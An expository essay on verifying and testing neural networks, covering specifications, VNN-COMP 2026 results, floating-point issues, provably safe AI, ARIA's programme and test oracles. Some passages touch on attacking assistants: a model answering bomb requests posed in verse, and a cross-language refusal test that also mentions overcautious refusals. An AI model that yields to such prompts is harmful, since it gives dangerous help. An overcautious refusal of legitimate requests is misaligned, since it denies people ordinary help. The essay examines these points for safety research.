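Geng and colleagues propose to build the specification from the network's internal activity. In the networks they study, each internal unit, or neuron, is either active or inactive for a given image. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons even when their pixel values differ greatly.

The method runs every training image of a digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. The digit's activation pattern consists of the neurons that are active in at least a share δ of these images and those that are inactive in at least that share. *P* is now the condition that *x* produces the pattern for 1, and *Q* is the condition that the network answers 1. Geng and colleagues verified patterns that cover up to 84% of the MNIST test images.

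Choosing δ involves a trade-off. A high δ keeps only the neurons on which nearly all the training images agree, so the pattern is short and easy to match. Adding up Geng and colleagues' figures for the ten digits shows the effect on the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
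| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The objection is that the precondition no longer describes the image. A successful proof shows that whenever these neurons in the middle of the network are in these states, the network answers 1, but not that the image is a 1. If a network has learned something wrong, its patterns will reflect that, and the proofs may still succeed.

Geng and colleagues show a test image that matches their verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7. They use it to illustrate that data can be imperfect, and the label may indeed be wrong. But in that case neither the label nor the pattern can be trusted to define the correct output, as a specification must, and somebody has to look at the image to find out which is wrong.

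Geng and colleagues (2024) make the patterns more general by removing neurons that the proof doesn't need. They tested this on the set of ACAS Xu inputs for which "weak left" is the right advice in one kind of head-on encounter. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of the set, and the best pattern covered 32.43%. This is a large improvement, but it leaves about two thirds of the set uncovered, even though the problem has only five inputs. For VGG-19, a much larger image network, they could estimate patterns but not formally verify them.

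### An assistant that must not help cause harm

A company might want its AI assistant never to help anyone cause harm. *P* would have to allow every conversation a user could start. *Q* is harder to specify, because whether a reply satisfies it depends on who reads the reply and what they do next, and neither fact is in *x* or *f*(*x*). For example, a reply that explains how much of a certain medicine is dangerous could help a nurse prevent an overdose or a poisoner cause one.

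Specifying harm is difficult in a different way from specifying a classifier's correct output. The true label of a picture of a dog is a fact about the picture, even though nobody can write the function that finds it, whereas the harm that follows from a reply is not a fact about the text. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A specification against misinformation, for example, would have to state whether a genuine photograph with a misleading caption counts.

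Some narrower requirements on an assistant do fit the formula. A developer can specify that it never prints a stored password, or that it never transfers more than £100 until the user has pressed a confirmation button. Both requirements refer to events that the surrounding software can observe. They may be well worth proving, but an assistant could satisfy many such requirements and still explain to a user how to poison someone.

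OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. These are specifications in the everyday sense, since they describe how the companies want their models to behave. A specification can be written in prose, as these are. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), points out that processors typically have only prose specifications. These run to hundreds of pages, and their ambiguities surface when two implementations disagree.

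A processor manual describes operations on bits in registers, so an engineer can translate it into mathematics. CompCert's proof relies on a formal definition of this kind. An instruction to weigh the value of an answer against its risks doesn't translate in the same way, so a verifier can't use it. Applying the instruction takes the same judgement that the model is supposed to exercise.

Curl's security team relied on the project's documentation to dismiss three of Mythos's findings. A behaviour document can likewise help human reviewers decide whether a particular reply was a failure, even without a rule that covers every reply in advance. These documents are therefore usable but imprecise specifications for testing. Nobody yet knows how to translate them into the form a proof would need.

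### The software that runs the network

Inference, the process of running a trained model to get its output, has an exact specification, but it's easy to confuse with the part of an AI system that doesn't have one. Donaldson points out that inference is unusually clean for such a large piece of software. The model's next output is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text.

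The software that serves a model to customers saves time and memory by reusing earlier results when it evaluates this function and by processing many users' requests together on one graphics processor. Mistakes in these optimizations could let one customer's data reach another, or let an attacker bring the service down. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to prove that a fast implementation computes the same function as the plain mathematical definition.

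The postcondition in that proof is *f*<sub>fast</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>weights</sub>(*x*), so the function that the weights define serves as the specification. If that function gives bomb-making instructions to anyone who asks in verse, a verified server will return the same instructions. Such a proof would be valuable, but describing the result as a "formally verified language model" would be badly misleading. Training produced the learned function, and no similar document specifies what that function should have been.

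### When the specification of verified software is wrong

Even software specifications are sometimes incomplete or wrong. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems, two of them in the specifications, and a later study found more specification bugs in code that a large company uses.

Amazon Web Services has verified more than 20,000 lines of a C library of basic data structures, using 169 small proofs that each cover one piece of functionality. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these proofs to other tools and rechecking them. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports that they found no new bugs in the library but multiple errors in the specifications, and describes three of the errors in detail.

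- One specification defined a valid byte buffer. A buffer has a capacity, which is how much it can hold, and a length, which is how much it holds now. It may lack memory only if its capacity is zero, but the specification tested the length. It therefore accepted an empty buffer that claimed room for 100 bytes and had no memory behind it.
- Another checked a property only when *a* was less than *b* − 5 and also at least *b* + 5. Both can't be true, so the check never ran. The error may have survived for several years.
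- A third used a simplified stand-in for the function that deletes an entry from a table. The stand-in didn't reduce the count of entries, and this hid an error in the specification.

The second error corresponds to a *P* that no input satisfies, which makes the implication true for every *f*, including one that does nothing. Measuring which lines had run did not expose it, so Priya and colleagues used a separate check that every assertion is reachable. Their report of the first error led AWS to audit its proofs widely and fix many similar problems. They say they don't know what errors remain.

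Errors like these matter more as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA's call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three verification languages. Off-the-shelf language models, given the specifications and asked to write programs with proofs, succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean. Donaldson notes that a proof checker will reject a bad proof from a model but can't detect that the specification is wrong. He recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including by fuzzing.

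For some properties, neural networks differ from software only in degree. The ACAS Xu properties are partial and might contain errors, but so might the AWS specifications, and in both cases an engineer who notices a gap can add a clause. Correct labelling differs in kind, because no number of added clauses would fully specify *t*. "Don't help cause harm" also differs in kind, and would even if somebody solved the labelling problem, because the relevant facts lie outside the network's input and output.

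### The dispute over provably safe AI

Proposals to prove AI systems safe include *Provably safe systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Both call for proofs about what happens in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

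Adding a world model *M* repairs the formula, but the postcondition becomes *Q*(*M*(*f*(*x*))), which refers to predicted consequences. The postcondition can also involve probabilities. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Yang and Rinard's road and camera are a tiny world model of this kind. The question is whether anyone could build one for the harms people worry about.

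Critics reply that any such proof is about a model of the world, and that the world itself may behave differently. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check its software for internal flaws. Their proof didn't cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the rover's computer. Companies have put a great deal of money and formal analysis into autonomous vehicles, but nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

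The harms of most concern are also harder to model than a landing. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never make anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements of real bodies as a starting point. A buyer would then have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

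Some of these criticisms don't apply to everything that advocates of provable safety propose. They also propose synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated bodies. Omohundro answers more broadly that engineers should design systems that can be verified. No method can verify every possible program, but a designer needs to verify only the one they choose to build. He adds that engineers already have precise models of materials, fluids and circuits, and that AI may soon make proofs easy to produce. People could then accept a design from an AI system they don't trust, provided it came with a proof that a trusted checker had verified. He focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI systems, a more modest aim than proving that an AI system will behave well.

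This answer works for requirements on the system itself. A programmer can design a controller so that it provably never runs two motors in opposite directions. It's much harder to prove that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database, because the specification would have to describe that database, including the unknown bug. "Don't cause harm" is a requirement of this second kind, and the difficulty is in *Q* and *M*, while better design changes *f*.

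The DNA synthesiser falls between the two. A proof could usefully guarantee that the machine refuses every sequence on the list. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a dangerous sequence that none of them had thought of would pass.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands in 2026

ARIA, a British government funding agency, has been testing ideas like these since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the programme's budget as £59 million. In April 2025 the programme included nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems.

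In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", frameworks that make its safety verifiable.

In May 2026 the programme changed direction for two reasons, according to its director, Ammann. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. It still hopes to extend its work to systems that contain neural networks, such as a neural controller for a power grid, but is focusing first on cybersecurity. It is due to end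 in late 2027.

The £20 million cybersecurity call funds three to six teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. Keystone is one of the funded projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further application round that opened on 4 September 2026, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November.

ARIA's reason for choosing cybersecurity fits the formula well. An attack on software consists of sending it bits, so the routes of attack are bounded and can, in principle, be described completely. ARIA explicitly excludes social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person, along with misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Those attacks involve people and physical surroundings that a program's specification doesn't describe.

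Even within these limits, ARIA doesn't expect proof to be enough, because the specification may be incomplete and the threat model may omit real attacks. So the call also funds an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the other teams spend six weeks building and verifying a system, and the red team then spends a week trying to break it.

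## What neural network verifiers prove

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks even though specifications are hard to write. They have built more than a dozen verifiers, and since 2020 an annual competition has compared these tools on a shared set of networks and properties.

### Bounds and case splits

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the tools work:

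*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU, the operation from Albarghouthi's toy network, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose *x* can be any number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. This is true because *y* is the distance of *x* from zero, but we could not prove it by testing individual values of *x*, however many we tried.

Interval bound propagation sends the whole range of inputs through the network at once.

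1. *x* lies between −1 and 1, and so does −*x*.
2. ReLU(*x*) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*).
3. The sum of the two lies between 0 and 2.

The result, *y* ≤ 2, is correct but too weak. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although the first reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = −1.

Splitting the range at *x* = 0 fixes this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so *y* = −*x*, which is at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

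A split helps because a ReLU neuron is linear once we know the sign of its input. But if the bounds leave *k* neurons undecided, there may be 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2<sup>300</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Verifiers avoid most of these cases with a procedure called branch and bound, which recomputes the bounds after each split and drops a case as soon as its bounds prove the property. One split can also settle several neurons, as it did in the example.

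Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1, so these linear bounds prove the property without a split. They fit this small example unusually well. Other tools use zonotopes, which also track how neurons depend on the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. In a deep network, each layer adds some slack to the bounds, and the tools have to split again.

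No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to doubt that any can, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) represents "*a* or *b* or *c*" as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if all are 0. Requiring *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) = 0 forces an input between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1. With these pieces, anyone can turn a large puzzle of this type into a question about a network. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which computer scientists have failed to do for decades and mostly believe to be impossible.

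Given enough time, a complete verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample. An incomplete one may also return "unknown", as one using only interval bounds would for *y* ≤ 1. Both can be sound, meaning that any property they report as proved is true. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

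### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that they applied to the ACAS Xu networks. Some properties took seconds to check, others took days, and some runs never finished. The same networks are still used as a benchmark, which makes the field's progress easy to see. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools solved all of them. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an encounter in which the network violates it.

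Thirteen tools entered the competition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of its results follow, ordered from the smallest network to the largest.

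| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's variants get the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about which advice to give | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Same | 36 of 45 |
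| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same, with between one and all 150,528 pixel values free to change | 18 of 18 |

Nearly a third of the instances behind the 94% figure come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without them the figure is 91%. An instance also counts as solved if a tool finds a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 36 solved traffic sign instances were solved this way. Most importantly, researchers chose the instances to be hard but not hopeless for current tools, so the percentage doesn't measure what share of useful properties a verifier could prove.

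The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner did better on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, than on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel value vary, which presumably leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

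ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and every other entrant fewer. ACT may have proved all 200, but its score is weak evidence of this, because the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. A tool that wrongly declared every instance proved would probably also score 200, and the creators warn that the benchmark may not expose such errors.

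SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool, so its results suggest how much the sophisticated methods add. It searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input to make the output worse. If that fails, it tries linear bounds, and it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, on these benchmarks a simple search found most of the violations, and the more sophisticated methods were needed mainly to prove that there were none.

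Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. On the main track, the organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck and one for the winner.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Most of the image properties in the competition are local robustness properties. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If every number may change by at most 1, there are up to 3<sup>3,072</sup> possible images, which is more than 10<sup>1,465</sup>. A proof covers all of these images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person.

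Researchers summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that small changes don't alter the label. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained specifically to make certification succeed. One labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 of the full range of pixel values. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training for the larger changes greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, even though 8/255 is still a small change.

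Randomised smoothing offers a probabilistic certificate instead. It replaces the classifier *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*, which returns the answer that *f* is most likely to give when somebody adds random noise to the image. If *f* says "cat" on noisy copies with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, then *g* says "cat" for every image within a distance of

σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

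where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *f* says "cat" on all of 1,000 noisy copies. If *p* were below 0.993, the chance of this happening would be less than one in 1,000. We can therefore be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a distance of about 0.61. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each pixel value can change by just under 3/255.

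This works for networks of any size because it only has to run them. But the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, every answer takes many runs, and the guarantee applies only to *g*, not to the original *f*.

### Proofs about language models

The safeNLP benchmark is closer to the concerns of AI safety than most of the others. One of its datasets contains users' questions about whether they are talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They drew the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. A verifier must check whether a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

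The winning tool proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to 662. A proof covers rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, but other rewordings of the same question may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the problem people care about and the vectors a verifier works on. The verifier also examined only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger language model that produced the embeddings.

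A few researchers have applied verification inside a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which earlier words to draw on, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The work handled each sample in about a second in the first layer, which is impressive for a network with 124 million parameters. But it used five samples, and the guarantees concern attention in those layers, not the text that GPT-2 goes on to produce. (Proofs of this kind depend on interpretability, and a later section returns to them.)

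Deployed language models are far larger. A model with three billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, has 24 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2 and about 40,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Those transformers also had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

Verifying a model on every possible text is even harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts that are ten fragments long. This argument doesn't apply to verifiers that read the weights, but they still need a compact description of the inputs, and a box of embeddings describes texts poorly.

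### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation. The rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

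Manino and colleagues give the example of the function SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|), which never decreases as *x* grows. A proof over the real numbers would confirm this. But in 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, while SoftSign of a number about three millionths larger is 0.93749994, so the program lacks a property that the mathematical function has. They report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

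Counterexamples seem to remain valid in code more often than proofs do. When some networks from an earlier competition were translated into C, at least one known counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 violated properties. This result offers little assurance about proofs, because a proof fails if rounding creates a single exception anywhere in the range it covers.

The obvious remedy is to verify the code that actually runs, but tools made for ordinary software don't yet work well on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs, which ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for most of the programs in advance, and for the simplest functions they had found it by trying every possible 32-bit input. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools on average gave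 the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Most of the tools were 2024 versions, and the benchmark has since become part of the main software verification competition, which may push developers to improve their tools.

Rounding also affects how VNN-COMP's organisers judge counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample through the network in one fixed software environment, and it could overturn another tool's claimed proof only if it violated the original property with no tolerance. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample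 still got full points, but the organisers didn't penalise tools that claimed a proof. The fixed environment makes the results reproducible, but the reference run still has rounding errors. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and 58 from nnenum, though these totals include counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Wrong proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers can refute a claim that a property holds only if they know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, then reports that a property holds if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them because nobody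 showed that they were false. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for software such as CompCert.

### Supposing a perfect verifier

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to verifying AI systems was mainly about scale, and the results above support him. To see what would remain if scale stopped mattering, suppose someone built a verifier that accepts a network of any size, a precondition and a postcondition. Within a second, it returns either a correct proof about the network as it really runs or a real counterexample.

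Three tools can each answer every question in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark within two minutes per question. Apart from rounding errors, engineers can therefore find out exactly which networks obey which rules, and retrain the ones that fail. But these results don't show whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice will avoid each other, and a faster verifier wouldn't show this either, because the rules exclude only some bad advice.

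In robust image classification, we can calculate the most that a better verifier could improve certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0% certified accuracy, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images. Proving all of them robust would raise certified accuracy to only 72.6%. For the network trained for larger changes, it would rise from 35.5% to at most 36.8%. The other uncertified images fail because the network misclassifies them or because a small change alters its answer, so certifying them would require a better network. None of these certificates would cover a new photograph that differs from every test image by more than the allowed amount.

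A perfect verifier would be more useful for language models, where today's tools can prove little. Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties people verify into three kinds, each with a plausible use.

- Geometric properties concern the neighbourhood of given inputs, or compare two networks on them. A company could prove that a compressed version of its assistant gives the same answers as the original on a stated set of inputs. If the original gives dangerous answers, so will the compressed version.
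- Hyper-properties apply to all inputs, not only those close to known data. An example is global robustness, which requires similar inputs to get similar outputs everywhere. For an assistant this is often the wrong thing to ask for, since adding the word "not" to a question should change the answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that enforcing a limit of this kind would also stop a transformer from making the sharp distinctions it needs.
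- Domain-specific properties state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, like the ACAS Xu rules. A company could prove that no prompt of any length the model accepts will make the assistant print a certain password. Red-teamers can never establish that, and it would be a real gain in security. The proof wouldn't exclude printing the password backwards, unless somebody thought of adding that to the postcondition.

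People would surely write more specifications if a tool existed that could check them. The competition gave a small example this year when it introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language that has a formal grammar and can express properties of several networks at once. Researchers quickly wrote benchmarks in it. But a better language doesn't define harm, and without a definition the verifier has no postcondition to check.

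One way around this is to let a second network define the postcondition. The competition includes a benchmark in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A company could likewise train a network to rate replies as harmful or harmless, and use the perfect verifier to prove that its assistant never produces a reply rated harmful. If the proof succeeded, it would cover every conversation. But the assistant could still produce harmful replies that the second network wrongly rates as harmless, and the verifier could not identify them.

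## Recognising a failure when a test produces one

Testers need an oracle, a way to judge whether a run has failed, as much as verifiers need a postcondition. A network that rates replies as harmful or harmless is one example. An oracle is easier to supply than a postcondition because it only has to judge the run that has just happened, while a postcondition has to cover every input in advance. For some kinds of software fault, engineers have built oracles that are almost perfect.

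### Alarms that are cheap and nearly always right

Fuzzing succeeded largely because crashes are easy to recognise. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call a crash detector an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that buffer overflows are nearly always errors, and needs no specification or knowledge of what the program is for. It also suits random inputs, because a crash counts as a failure on nearly any input, even nonsense. Rules about correct answers, however, usually tie particular inputs to particular outputs, so someone would have to work out the right output for each new input.

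Many memory faults don't cause a crash, and Heartbleed usually didn't. AddressSanitizer turns such silent faults into crashes. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes how the tool works.

1. When the program asks for a block of memory, the tool reserves some extra space on either side, called a redzone. No correct program should ever touch it.
2. The tool keeps a table with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A 0 means the program may use all eight, a number *k* from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first *k*, and a negative number means it may use none.
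3. The compiler adds a check to the program's reads and writes. The check looks up the table and halts the program if the access isn't allowed.
4. When the program gives a block back, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse, so that a late access also sets off the alarm.

Suppose the four bytes passed to the copying function are in their own block of memory. Their entry in the table is 4, so the tool stops the function when it tries to read a fifth byte. Programs ran 73% slower on average with the checks, which is still easily fast enough for fuzzing.

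*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which the tester believes a faulty run was fine, from a false alarm, in which the tester believes a good run was faulty. AddressSanitizer misses some faults, such as a read so far out of bounds that it jumps over the redzone and lands in another block the program is allowed to use. But false alarms are extremely rare. Serebryany and colleagues found a few during development, including one from a compiler optimisation that read four bytes of a three-byte object, and fixed them all. LLVM, the compiler project that distributes the tool, advises anyone who thinks they have found a false positive to look again, though it lists a few exceptions. Google's sanitizer team, which has built similar detectors for data races and uses of uninitialised memory, lists "zero tolerance for false positives" among its main principles.

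Fuzzing can tolerate misses much better than false alarms. A fuzzer that misses a bug today may trigger it more obviously tomorrow, but a developer has to investigate every alarm. The fuzzers testing lean-zip ran it about 106 million times. If their oracle had wrongly flagged 1% of those runs, developers would have had to find the two real bugs among more than a million reports.

Language models that audit code also benefit from AddressSanitizer, which Carlini and colleagues call a "perfect crash oracle". They had not yet seen a false positive in their FFmpeg work. When they tested an earlier model, Opus 4.6, they reported 112 bugs to Firefox, and all of them were real. A memory checker could not have settled the dispute over the three false positives in the curl report, because that dispute was about what curl should do.

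### When nobody knows the right answer

Some programs, such as those that forecast the weather, are written because nobody knows the answers. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these programs "non-testable". The name is a little too pessimistic, because testers have found ways to test them without knowing the answers.

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree. Csmith does this with C compilers. Differential testing works less well for shader compilers (shaders are small programs that compute the colour of each pixel). Shading language rules are deliberately loose about rounding so that many graphics processor designs can follow them. Two correct processors may therefore draw slightly different images, and there is no single correct image to compare them with.

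Metamorphic testing runs one program on several related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. Donaldson describes an example for databases. A condition such as "age is over 5" must be true, false or unknown for each row of a table. A tester can ask the database for all the rows, and then separately for those where the condition is true, false and unknown. If the first query returns 1,000 rows and the other three return 999 in total, the tester knows the database has a bug without knowing how many people in the table are over 5.

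GraphicsFuzz applies this idea to shaders, as Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*.

1. Take an existing shader and draw its image.
2. Make random changes that shouldn't affect the image. For example, add an instruction to stop early if *a* > *b*, and when the shader runs, set *a* to 0 and *b* to 1. The instruction never takes effect, but the compiler doesn't know the two values and has to deal with it.
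3. Draw the changed shader's image on the same device. Small differences may come from rounding, but a large one suggests a compiler bug.
4. Undo the changes, a few at a time, for as long as the images still differ. What remains is a small edit that triggers the bug, and the compiler's developers can start from there.

The method only compares images drawn by the same device, so disagreements between processors no longer matter. It exposed more than 60 bugs. In several cases the original shader drew the wrong image and some changed shaders drew the right one. A mismatch therefore proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which image is wrong, and a compiler that spoiled both images in the same way would pass.

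Donaldson regards metamorphic relations as partial specifications. Someone has to know the programming language well enough to be sure that a change preserves a program's meaning, and he compares each argument that a change does so to a small theorem. Testing a neural network this way requires similar knowledge about its inputs.

### Labels and relations for classifiers

The usual oracle for an image classifier is a set of labelled test images. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, warns that this oracle can be wrong. If a picture shows a bucket of oranges, the label could reasonably be "bucket" or "oranges". Seca describes researchers who trained several different models and looked for images on which the models disagreed. This differential test helped to find ambiguous labels, so the fault it exposed was sometimes in the oracle. The oracle also doesn't cover new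 images generated by a fuzzer, because nobody has labelled them.

Even a clear mistake by a classifier may not count as a bug. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, point out that nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. The mistake could come from poor training data, an unsuitable design or an error in the code, and a tester can't tell which from the answer alone.

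Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore looked for relations that only an error in the code would break. One of their programs recognised handwritten digits with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares images by adding up terms for each pixel. The order of the terms doesn't change the sum, so shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way and retraining the classifier should give the same answers with the same scores. When they planted bugs in this program and in a neural network program, their relations caught 71% of them.

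This is a good oracle for the training code. It doesn't test whether training produced a good classifier, because correct code will pass even if the training data is bad.

Testers can also use relations that the trained network itself should satisfy. One is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an image do not change its label. Unlike the relation for shuffled pixels, these relations come from people's expectations and may have exceptions. For example, a picture of a cat keeps its label when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9.

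A tester could translate a seemingly dangerous request from English into French and check whether an AI assistant refuses both versions or answers both. If it refuses one and answers the other, the tester has found an inconsistency without having to define harm. The test is well worth doing because software can run it on thousands of requests. However, an assistant that gives dangerous help in both languages passes. When the assistant refuses only one version, someone still has to read the replies to decide whether the answer was dangerous or the refusal was overcautious.

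### Human raters

When no other oracle exists, a person has to judge whether each output is correct. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost. It rises when a machine generates the tests, because arbitrary inputs take longer to understand than familiar ones. A person who spent one minute on each of the 106 million runs of lean-zip, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 880 years. The fuzzers and their automatic checks took 19 hours.

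Paying many people to share the work reduces the delay, but they need to know what a correct result looks like. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, online workers could act as oracles for software, but they needed enough documentation to tell correct output from incorrect. Most people could judge whether a chatbot's reply is rude, but judging whether its instructions for making a toxin would work takes a chemist. Chemists are scarcer and can also be mistaken.

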